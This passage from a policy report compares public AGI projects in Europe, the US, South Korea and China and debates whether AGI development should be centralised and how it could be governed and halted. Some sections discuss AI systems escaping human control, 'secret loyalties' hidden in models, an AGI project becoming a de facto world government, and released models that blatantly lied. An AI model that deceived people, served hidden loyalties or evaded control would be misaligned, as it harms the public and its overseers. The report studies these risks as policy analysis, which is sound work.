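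The EU has meanwhile paid for other models. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced a competition to fund a single project to train a frontier model. The Italian company Domyn leads a consortium that can use public supercomputers to train a model with 400 billion weights, according to InternetUA's *ШІ-суперкомп'ютер за 450 млн доларів* (2026). The cloud company OVHcloud has trained its own model on the German supercomputer Jupiter. Germany has set aside another €125 million to help create frontier laboratories in Europe (TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026)). Together these projects divide Europe's experienced people and computing time among several teams, though each may be sensible on its own.

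### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), it will combine public computing capacity and private investment in a research laboratory. Libnanews reports in *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) that the project is non-profit and that private partners have pledged €800 million over five years.

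Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the lab's initial funding at more than €1 billion and says work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. Paperjam's *IA* reports that the governments have yet to decide how much each will contribute, so their share is less certain.

The public computing time may come to 100 million chip-hours a year, though this figure needs some caution because it comes from an AI-written news summary, Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026). It equals about 11,400 chips running all year, whereas the laboratory that the Centre for Future Generations proposed would have 400,000. If each chip had a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieved 40% of it, a year's allowance would provide 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a third of what xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025. Newer chips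 might double or triple the total.

EFAI is therefore too small to compete on scale, and does not seem to intend to. Le Fil IA reports that it will study new kinds of AI architecture, such as models of the physical world. Its funding and research aim are close to those of LeCun's AMI Labs. A laboratory like this could matter more than its budget suggests if today's language models can't lead to AGI, but if they can, larger projects will probably get there first.

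The project appears to have grown out of the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission announced in November 2025. In January, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that the launch was planned for late March. The initiative's early priorities included AI agents, robotics and world models (MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*). The project launched eight months later than planned, with five more countries taking part.

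The Centre for Future Generations supported the earlier plan. Its *Frontier AI initiative* argues that a non-profit can try riskier ideas because it has no commercial pressure to keep releasing products. It also urges the founders to avoid deciding by consensus and to put both technical and political people on the board. The laboratory it describes would hand successful projects over to companies once private investors were ready to fund them. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* likewise describes the seven states' venture as a way to foster European start-ups. A laboratory that hands over its best projects might be very good for European industry, but it would probably not build AGI.

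It is also unclear who will have the final say at EFAI. It has an advisory committee whose members include Piotr Sankowski, the head of a Polish research institute, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). But advisers cannot settle a dispute between seven governments and the private partners who supply most of the money.

### The gigafactories and the name "CERN for AI"

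The EU is spending far more on buildings and chips. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each (Science Business). It called the partnership "akin to a CERN for AI" (EUbusiness).

By July 2026, when the Commission invited bids, the four sites had become seven. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that the Commission is offering €10 billion of public money and hopes companies will add €20 billion. The EU itself will contribute at most €500 million to each of four sites and €1 billion to each of three larger ones (eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*). That makes €5 billion, so the other half of the public money would presumably come from member states. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’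 in a €30bn bid*, counts only about €1 billion as committed. Both figures could be right if most of the €10 billion is an upper limit that governments have not yet budgeted for.

The plan depends heavily on private investors. At the price the Centre for Future Generations used, 100,000 chips would cost about €3.3 billion, excluding buildings and power lines. Public funding averages €1.4 billion a site, enough for fewer than half of those chips. Bidding closed on 12 November, and eWeek expects the Commission to name the winners in early 2027. The sites should open by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026).

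Europe has about 5% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September a group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager called for 15% by 2030. The gigafactories would help reach that target, but they would not form a laboratory. The European Commission describes them as "private-led" and wants researchers, companies and public bodies to share the computing power. Each site could train a large model, but no one is responsible for choosing a model for all seven to build.

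This is why Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of playing with words. They object, among other things, that CERN takes only public money, to keep private interests out of its decisions, whereas companies would pay for two-thirds of the gigafactories. EFAI, which was launched after they wrote, is closer to what they want because it is a laboratory with its own research aims. But it would still fail by their standards, because it has no treaty, its private pledges last five years, and it relies on private money even more than the gigafactories do.

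### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and put the Department of Energy in charge because it already owns the national laboratories and many of the country's fastest supercomputers. The department is to connect these with scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories in one platform.

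An executive order can direct federal agencies, but Congress has to fund them each year. A later president could also cancel the mission without Congress. The US-China Commission had asked Congress to establish its AGI programme, which would have given the programme a firmer legal basis.

The department's first investments, in December 2025, came to about $320 million. Matching the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP today would take more than 370 times as much. This comparison somewhat understates Genesis's size because it leaves out the department's existing computers and everything it has spent since, but Genesis is still clearly far smaller than a wartime project.

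It also has a different purpose, which is to double the productivity of American research within ten years. The order told the department to choose at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and in July 2026 the department picked 278 projects. Spreading money over so many projects is a reasonable way to find out where AI helps scientists, but it is close to the opposite of what Groves did and has more in common with the energy research of the 1970s.

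The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* calls Genesis the country's flagship "SI-for-Science initiative" (SI stands for super intelligence) and lists 15 federal agencies as participants. The agencies are to solve problems "using super intelligence", but nothing in that description requires them to build a system more capable than the ones companies already sell. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that agreed to take part.

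Genesis could still leave the government better placed to start an AGI project. A month before the order, the department announced Solstice, a supercomputer with 100,000 AI chips that it plans to build with Nvidia and Oracle at a national laboratory near Chicago. With Solstice, the government would own or share enough chips for a training run like Grok 4's, but it would still lack experienced staff.

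### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea supports several teams doing the same job and drops the weakest. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It gave them chips, data and help with hiring, and asked for models that reached 95% of the performance of the world's best. The ministry planned to review the teams every six months until two remained.

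The teams presented their first models after about five months. SK Telecom's model had 519 billion weights, almost three times as many as BLOOM. All five teams could move quickly because they already had engineers and earlier models, and because the state provided chips without first building a data centre.

The ministry had planned to drop one team at the first review, in January 2026, but dropped two. NC AI scored too low. Naver, one of the country's largest technology companies, was dropped because part of its model used weights from Alibaba's Qwen, and the ministry wanted models that Koreans had trained from scratch. The ministry then reopened the contest to fill a place and in February chose another start-up, Motif Technologies.

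Naver's exit shows that the goals of building the best possible model and being independent can conflict. A government that wants the best model should let teams build on good foreign work, but independence requires forbidding this, and the government may lose a strong team as a result. An AGI project would face the same choice about published Chinese models.

### Is there a Chinese AGI project?

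Some evidence suggests that the Chinese government might be running a large, centrally funded AGI project. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should develop AI through its "whole-nation system", the term officials use for mobilising state resources around a strategic goal. The state also supports laboratories with an explicit interest in AGI, including the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020. According to press reports in 2025, the authorities restricted foreign travel by some of DeepSeek's staff, a restriction governments do not usually place on employees of ordinary software companies.

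Most of the visible evidence is against China having a large, centrally funded AGI project. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others train separate models, compete for the same customers and publish much of their work. A national AI investment fund set up in January 2025 has ¥60 billion (about $8 billion) for the whole industry. That is roughly 1% of what four American companies expect to spend on capital projects in 2026. The State Council's main AI policy of 2025, "AI Plus", sets targets for how widely people and firms use AI. This agrees with what Chan and Luong told American policymakers about Chinese priorities.

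China does seem to have a project like the Manhattan Project, but it is for making chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the state and Huawei were coordinating a secret effort to copy the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. Engineers in Shenzhen had built a working prototype, but it had not yet produced usable chips. This goal suits a crash programme much better than AGI does, because people know such a machine is possible and can tell when it works.

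China could also have a secret AGI project, but it would need a large number of advanced chips, which Chinese developers are short of. Most likely, China has a strong industrial policy for AI and several state laboratories, but no single project to build AGI.

### Size, speed and control

Public projects are about as far behind the companies as they were in 2022, when BLOOM's training run was about 50 times smaller than GPT-4's. If private training runs keep growing by a factor of 2.4 to 4 a year, the largest will use 3–8 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the middle of 2027, when EFAI should be starting work. That is 20 to 60 times what EFAI could use, even if its researchers put a whole year of its reported computing time into one run.

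How quickly projects have moved has depended mostly on what they had at the start. South Korea's teams produced models in five months and BigScience in 14, because both used existing computers. EFAI will have taken about 18 months from the first announcement to its opening, if it is the project that France and Germany announced in 2025. The gigafactories will have taken more than three years. If private training runs grew fourfold a year, they would become eight times larger in 18 months and about 100 times larger in the time it takes to open a gigafactory. A government that wanted to catch up would do better to rent or requisition existing chips than to start by building a data centre.

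Paying for a project has not always given governments much control over it. France financed BLOOM's computing and left the design to volunteers. The EU will help pay for gigafactories that private groups run. South Korea's ministry has spent much less than the EU plans to, yet it has more control, because the teams know it will drop them if they miss its targets or break its rules. It can make that threat only because it has other teams to turn to, and a government with a single AGI project would have none.

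## Would one project do better than several competing ones?

If the United States merged its leading laboratories into one, it might gain speed, safety or secrecy, but it could no longer drop a weak team, as South Korea's ministry can. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examine this trade-off in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They define centralising as having only one Western project do pretraining, because the government has either merged the others into it or shut them down. "Western" means American in practice, since they expect no serious contenders outside the United States and China. Some of the best arguments on both sides come from readers' comments on the paper.

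### Would a merger speed up the work?

Berg and Ho estimated that pooling American AI chips would be worth about a year of progress. Davidson and Hadshar think other effects could cancel the gain. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic, fewer groups would try competing ideas, and China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Merging rivals could also easily use up most of the year gained, since Google needed about eight months to announce a joint model after combining two laboratories it already owned.

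Xavier O'Rourke makes a different argument in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* A laboratory's speed depends on thousands of small decisions, such as whom to hire and how to fix a failing run, and O'Rourke expects a single project to make them less well than the best of several competitors would. If management quality followed a bell curve, the best of five laboratories would on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, while a single laboratory would be at the mean. A government could put the best laboratory in charge, but it might choose badly, since Google's models went from first place to outside the top 15 within months. Hadshar tentatively agreed that a merger was more likely to slow things down, but said a big enough gain in compute could change her mind.

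The commenters' main historical example is fusion. One argued that many small groups were learning quickly in the 1960s, until supporters of the tokamak, the reactor type ITER uses, won most of the funding for half a century. Another replied that poor magnets and materials held fusion back, and that the field probably centralised because fusion was hard. A third estimated from Wikipedia that about half of today's fusion companies use non-tokamak designs from the 1960s. Until one of those designs works, nobody can tell whether concentrating the funding slowed fusion's progress.

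Competition keeps the price of AI services close to the cost of running the models, so a monopoly could charge more and would have more to spend on research. It could also pay researchers less, because they could not leave for a competitor. But it could waste the money without losing ground to a competitor.

Some people would welcome a slower project because it would leave more time for safety research. Davidson and Hadshar find this reasonable, but they do not favour delay through bureaucracy, which also makes an organisation less competent.

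### Racing at home and with China

A company that stops to fix a safety problem may lose customers and staff to one that carries on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company might prefer a general slowdown but none wants to slow down alone. After a security breach at Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause its own training, Sam Altman said on a podcast that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development". In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter stating that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026).

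A single Western project would remove most of this pressure, though teams inside it might still compete. Davidson and Hadshar point out that competition can also improve safety, because it gives companies a reason to look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research and build systems that customers trust. Anthropic has pursued this "race to the top", but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), now argues that it is not enough and that the whole industry must slow down.

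One commenter noted that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that customers, including the commenter, used them anyway because they were so capable. Davidson agreed that this was a bad sign, but doubted that a typical government-led project would do much better. Other conversations had also made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but probably also better than six.

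Governments can restrain several companies without merging them. In 2026 the US government's export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These cases are good evidence that the government can control releases, but weaker evidence that it can restrain a race between companies, because a company can keep training new models and using them for its own research while a public release is on hold.

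A merger could either reduce or intensify racing with China. If it sped up American work, the United States might gain a larger lead, which would allow it to slow down later. But Davidson and Hadshar expect China to respond by speeding up too. The United States reacted that way to Japan's Fifth Generation project, although Chinese developers are short of advanced chips and may be unable to go much faster. Even with a comfortable lead, American politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to order a pause.

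In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that an American slowdown would slow China as well. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, and a slowdown would leave them less to copy or steal. By the same reasoning, a faster American project would speed up Chinese developers too, unless it protected its models much better than American companies do now.

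### Fewer targets, but a richer prize

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and would probably get more help from government specialists. One commenter illustrated the advantage with invented numbers. Suppose spies have a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. If they split their effort among three companies, they might have only a 33% chance at each, but their chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. For three companies to be as safe as the single project, the chance at each would have to fall to about 21%. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that all three models are equally worth stealing. The loss would be smaller if the company with the worst security also had the worst model.

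Davidson and Hadshar replied that a single project would attract more determined attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. Another critic objected that a model of a given ability is worth the same to a thief no matter who built it. Hadshar answered that the merger itself would lead Chinese leaders to conclude that Washington thought AGI was decisive. She added that a national project might employ more people than the companies it replaced. In her example, three companies with 100 employees each become one project with 1,000, any of whom could be a spy.

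Hadshar expects the US government to be able to protect two to five projects to SL4 and perhaps SL5, the two highest levels on a five-level scale of security against theft. Companies do not yet have this level of security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former state-backed hackers, found severe vulnerabilities in the security of frontier AI. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the main aims were to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights. Anthropic thus admitted that its security fell short of the standard it wanted for its next generation of models.

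This suggests that companies need strict security rules, but not that they need to merge. Even the Manhattan Project, a single programme under military guard, did not keep out Soviet spies. Merging would probably help more against criminals and smaller states than against China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying.

### Who could expose abuse?

Davidson and Hadshar worry most about concentration of power. At present, experts at one company can spot misconduct at another and have a commercial reason to expose it. After a merger, few people outside the project would have the skills to spot misconduct. Outsiders might miss "secret loyalties", their term for hidden biases that make an AI system serve its developers or a small group of conspirators.

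The merger would also bring the project closer to the government, because the president can follow one project much more closely than five. Without competitors, the project could keep its best models for itself and sell weaker ones at a high price, leaving everyone else further behind. Davidson and Hadshar fear that a small group could use such an advantage to seize permanent control of the country. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that, if AI improved fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

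Having several companies would not guarantee a balance of power, because one might pull far ahead by automating its research. Davidson and Hadshar suggest ways to limit its lead. For example, a government could make the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. They also concede that a fierce race could give company heads an excuse to skip internal checks.

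A single project could have internal checks and balances, but officials could remove these more easily than they could create a new competitor. One commenter gave up on the idea of a US-led project after concluding that the president would put someone careless in charge. With several laboratories, a bad appointment would do less damage. We have little direct evidence, since nobody has yet held such a monopoly. The closest case is the atomic bomb, and very few people had a say in how to use it.

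### Why Davidson and Hadshar lean against a merger

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that centralising AGI development would probably be harmful because it would concentrate power, but they stress that they are very uncertain. They think how well a project is designed matters more than the number of projects. They say they could be wrong if security is possible only with a single project, if regulation fails to restrain companies, or if China cannot keep up.

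Their conclusion depends heavily on how likely they think AI systems are to escape human control. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. If it is 8%, for example, even a merger that eliminated the risk would lower it by only eight percentage points, which may not be worth a higher chance of dictatorship. The possible reduction would be five times as large if the risk were 40%. One critic would rather leave almost any group of people in charge than lose control to AI. Hadshar replied that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

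They also argue that rising costs do not make a single project inevitable. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two developers could share the market and both cover their costs. Governments can influence AI through contracts and partnerships without owning a laboratory.

### More projects, more chances of disaster

The critic who raises the most forceful objection in the comments compares building AGI to drawing balls from an urn, where some balls are aligned systems and others are misaligned. The critic believes that attacking humanity is easier than defending it, so one misaligned system could do more harm than several aligned ones could prevent. On this view, society should build as few systems as possible and inspect each one carefully before building another.

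Davidson answers that one good laboratory might save the rest by finding an alignment method that others could use, or by proving that ordinary training produces dangerous systems. More projects would also mean more chances of this. For illustration only, the table uses a 5% risk for the critic's argument and a 40% chance of success for Davidson's.

| Independent projects | Chance that at least one builds a dangerous system | Chance that at least one solves alignment |
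|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 2 | 10% | 64% |
| 3 | 14% | 78% |
| 6 | 26% | 95% |

Whether the last column can make up for the middle one depends on timing and on whether companies share what they learn. The critic doubts that companies would give competitors a valuable method. Davidson thinks one good laboratory can outweigh a bad one for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI can design world-ending weapons. The projects are also not fully independent, because a flaw in their shared methods could make them all fail together. A single project that trained six models in a row could face much the same risk as six projects that trained one each. The critic's argument therefore best supports somebody having the power to stop.

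### Does slowing down require a single project?

A single project would be easier to stop, because fewer people would have to agree. It might also have more time to spare. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom more than 6–12 months. If pooling chips added a year and China did not respond, the lead could reach 18–24 months. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, by the non-profit forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a plan to build a lead of at least a year and then use it for automated alignment research. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) also lists the chance to pause as a benefit of a monopoly.

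According to China's Fudan University, Anthropic proposed in 2026 that the leading laboratories slow down together, acknowledging that a pause by one company alone would achieve much less. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions.

Rules that apply to every company could achieve more. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own research. Gould and Bostock (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026) calculated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep working with the previous model. Larsen and Dean (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026) propose instead to cap the share of compute that companies spend on making models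 more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Both estimates come from speculative models of how AI will speed up research, so their relative sizes are more informative than the exact numbers.

The claim that only a single project can slow down is therefore too strong. A regulator with the power to halt every large training run could also slow development. The critic who proposed the urn argues that such strict regulation amounts to centralisation, but Davidson uses "centralisation" only for a single developer. The distinction matters because a regulator can stop a model without owning it. But a year's delay could use up the whole American lead if China carried on. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would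 take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. If so, neither a merger nor domestic rules would be enough without an agreement with China.

Even people who fear losing control of AI disagree about merging AGI projects. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

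### One body for the largest training runs

Davidson and Hadshar mention a compromise, which a comment under their note describes in more detail. One body would do all the pretraining and test the models for catastrophic risks. It could do further training only where this work required it, including to build AI agents for its own research. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, build products, sell access and check that each use was safe. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a related arrangement in which the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs through a public-private partnership.

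The design largely answers the objection about access. Customers could choose among competing suppliers, and the central body could not sell to the public, lobby politicians or use its models for other purposes. But it would still have the most powerful models before anyone else, along with agents that could improve them. Enforcing the restrictions would depend on outsiders noticing a breach and being able to stop it, which needs more work according to the comment itself.

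A single project would end the Western race in pretraining, but companies could still race to improve the models afterwards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit on how well pretrained models may predict text, and he acknowledges that it would not cover advances made outside pretraining. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports such a limit only as one measure among several. A pretraining monopoly would not cover those advances either, so it would need rules for the companies as well.

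Security depends on how the companies access the models. If the central body gave each of them a copy of the weights, a thief would have at least six targets instead of one. If it kept the weights and let companies adapt the models on its own computers, the weights would be easier to guard, but the body could cut off any company it disliked.

The compromise does least to encourage new ideas. Companies could experiment with products and later training, but anyone with a different approach to pretraining would have to persuade the only organisation allowed to try it. A government that shared Davidson's preference for two projects could license two such organisations. Each would have experts able to check the other's work, though some racing between them would resume.

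## How could one government organise the project?

A government that gave one or two organisations a monopoly on pretraining would still have to decide who owned the data centres and the weights, who employed the researchers, who covered the losses if the project failed and who could order it to stop. Governments have answered these questions for other technologies in at least five ways.

| Form | Who owns the assets | Who employs the researchers | Who bears the risk | Who can stop the work | Example |
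|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalised laboratory | Government | A state body or state-owned company | Government | Ministers | Rolls-Royce, 1971–87 |
| Contractor-run laboratory | Government | Contractor | Government | The department in charge or the laboratory's director | Los Alamos |
| Agency that buys from industry | Government owns what it buys | Mostly companies | Depends on the contract | The agency | NASA |
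| Competing firms with guaranteed purchases | Companies | Companies | Shared | Each company, for its own product | Operation Warp Speed |
| Partnership with security rules | Companies | Companies | Mostly companies | The company or a regulator | BWX Technologies |

### How the five forms work

Nationalising an AI company would be much cheaper after a collapse in private investment. When the cost of developing the RB211 jet engine bankrupted Rolls-Royce in February 1971, the British government bought the aero-engine business, finished the engine and owned the company until 1987. The shareholders had little bargaining power because the company had already failed. A government that bought a healthy AI company would have to pay its owners and take over its contracts, which for Anthropic include about $900 billion of future spending.

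The US government owns Los Alamos, but a contractor employs the staff. The University of California ran the laboratory alone until 2006, and a consortium that includes the university runs it now. The government repays the contractor's costs and adds a fee, so it carries nearly all the financial risk. It can change contractors while keeping the site and most of the staff. The laboratory's managers can stop work. In July 2004 the director halted almost all work after a laser injured a student and two classified disks seemed to be missing. Investigators concluded that the disks had never existed. Some work did not resume for months.

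An AGI project organised this way could give government-owned chips to a team that already knows how to use them. But if OpenAI ran the laboratory, it would also be selling its own models, whereas the University of California had no weapons business. The government would have to decide how much of the project's research OpenAI's staff could take back to their other work.

NASA set the requirements for Apollo's hardware, bought it from companies and kept enough engineers to check what they delivered. Its contract with Grumman for the lunar lander was worth less than $400 million at first. The lander eventually cost more than $2 billion, and NASA paid because it had agreed to cover Grumman's costs. A fixed price puts the risk of overruns on the supplier. Boeing agreed to one in 2014 for a capsule to carry NASA's astronauts, and has lost about $2 billion on it. No sensible company would offer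 a fixed price for AGI while nobody knows how large a training run it needs. An agency running an AGI project this way would also need people who could judge a contractor's training plan, and few of them work for governments.

Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines, backed six vaccines based on three technologies. Moderna took public money for development. Pfizer declined it and instead accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, with payment due only if regulators authorised the vaccine. Regulators authorised both vaccines in December 2020, seven months after the programme began. US regulators never authorised AstraZeneca's, so backing several vaccines was sensible. A similar AGI programme would keep the companies competing, but it would not pool their chips, and Berg and Ho think pooling chips is the main way a government could speed up the work. The programme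 would also need a test for AGI as clear as a vaccine trial.

A government could let AI companies keep ownership of their model weights but require them to protect the weights much as the United States requires for naval reactor fuel. BWX Technologies makes this fuel for the US Navy in its own plants in Virginia and Tennessee, with its own employees. Because the company handles highly enriched uranium, it needs a federal licence, armed guards and vetted staff. After a series of safety problems, the Tennessee plant suspended most production in December 2009 and needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's agreement to restart it. For AI companies, this arrangement would be the quickest to set up, since nobody would have to change employers, but the companies would still decide what to build.

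A contractor-run laboratory seems best for a government that insists on owning the weights, because the contractor can hire an existing team and pay more than the civil service. A government that mainly wants to prevent theft could settle for the partnership.

### What US law allows

A US president would probably need Congress to nationalise an AI company. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without Congress. The Defense Production Act of 1950 included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

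The act's remaining powers are broad. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) divides them into three groups. The president can require companies to accept and prioritise government contracts, offer loans, subsidies and purchase commitments to expand production, and make voluntary agreements with industry. To control the supply of a scarce material such as chips, the president must first find that it is essential to national defence and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

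In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out that a government could use this power to take so much of the country's computing supply that nobody else could train a frontier model. That would come close to nationalisation without a change of ownership. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

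Priority orders are rated "DO" for ordinary defence programmes or "DX" for the most urgent ones. A supplier must normally accept a rated order, fill DX orders before DO orders and DO orders before unrated ones, and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. President Kennedy gave Apollo a DX rating in 1962, and the US-China Commission wanted one for the AGI project's supplies. With that rating, Nvidia would have to fill the project's orders first. But the United States cannot impose rated orders on factories in Taiwan, which make most of Nvidia's best chips. A DX rating also helps less if many programmes have one.

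The Pentagon has already threatened to use the Defense Production Act against an AI company. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February Hegseth threatened to invoke the act if the company did not give in by that Friday. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argues that the law's ambiguities could help either side, and that what the act allows depends on exactly what the government demands. Ordering chips ahead of other customers is a familiar use of the act, but ordering a company to train a new kind of model would be much less familiar.

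That Friday, the administration apparently dropped that threat and instead declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, with six months to wind down its military work, Lawfare reported. In August, a court in California found one such designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a divided federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation made under a different law.

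The Defense Production Act also has to be renewed regularly. It lapsed for ten months in 1990–91 and again in the autumn of 2025. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts during a lapse, though they can arguably place rated orders under existing ones. Most of the act's powers were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. A House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend them to 2031 but allow priority orders only in a declared emergency or disaster. This is a modest limit, since the president can declare a national emergency.

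### Paying for it every year

Companies sign contracts for chips and electricity many years ahead, while Congress usually approves money one year at a time. The US-China Commission therefore asked Congress for "broad multiyear contracting authority", as The Washington Times (2024) reported. Under such authority, an agency can sign a contract for several years before Congress has approved all the money. If Congress later refuses to pay, the agency cancels the contract and compensates the supplier. Such contracts make suppliers more willing to build factories, but a future Congress can still end the project.

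Even starting the project could be slow. Congress did not pass a full-year budget in time, so a stopgap law funds federal agencies until 11 December 2026. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that agencies may not begin any project that had no funding in the previous fiscal year, and that the law blocks some new multiyear purchases. An AGI project designed over the summer could not have started on 1 October, the first day of the fiscal year, unless Congress had written an exception into the law.

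The Defense Production Act offers some money, but too little for a project on the scale of Apollo. The Pentagon asked for $30.4 billion under the act for the 2027 fiscal year, mostly for things such as minerals, chemicals and missiles. The whole request is about an eighth of the $244 billion a year in Berg and Ho's plan.

### Would the researchers come?

The normal federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, far less than leading AI companies pay. A contractor can pay more, although the government limits how much of each salary it will reimburse. Paying 200 experienced researchers $5 million each would cost $1 billion a year, only 0.4% of Berg and Ho's budget. It would be harder to persuade Congress to let a public project pay some of its staff more than ten times the president's salary.

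Security clearances would exclude many of the best candidates, because normally only US citizens can hold one. The *Global AI Talent Tracker*, by the think tank MacroPolo, found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than the share who had earned them in the United States. Some have since become citizens, but checking them would still take months. The Manhattan Project made exceptions for people such as Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when his team achieved the first chain reaction. But Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist whom the British had vetted, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. A government could let foreign researchers work on safety tests or small experiments and keep them away from the weights, but this would somewhat hinder the close cooperation that large training runs need.

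The government also could not order researchers to take part. The Defense Production Act lets a president compel people and companies to accept contracts, but it excludes employment contracts, so a president could make Anthropic accept an order but could not make its engineers stay to fill it. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Researchers have more bargaining power when only a few hundred people can do the job.

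Military secrecy would put off some of these people, and others would object to racing China. The more than 1,000 AI employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing might join only if they believed the project could stop. A credible procedure for stopping it could help with recruitment as well as safety.

### Who could stop a training run?

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development. Her report, which draws on interviews with specialists, proposes seven safety features for a government that does:

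1. Technical staff would have to report dangers quickly and could dissent without retaliation.
2. Staff and leaders could halt development, and work would resume only after a safety review.
3. A civilian Board of technical experts would have legal power over the riskiest decisions.
4. Auditors would check the safety work, and a separate team would estimate the remaining risk.
5. A geopolitics division would track rivals and prepare for crises such as the theft of weights.
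6. A separate research project would develop ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI.
7. A plan for automated research would limit what AI systems could do without supervision.

The technical teams would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and also whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability or effective compute grew by a set multiple. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's rules required new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If compute grew 400-fold, as it would from Grok 4 to Berg and Ho's run, the strictest of these rules would trigger eight reports and the loosest three.

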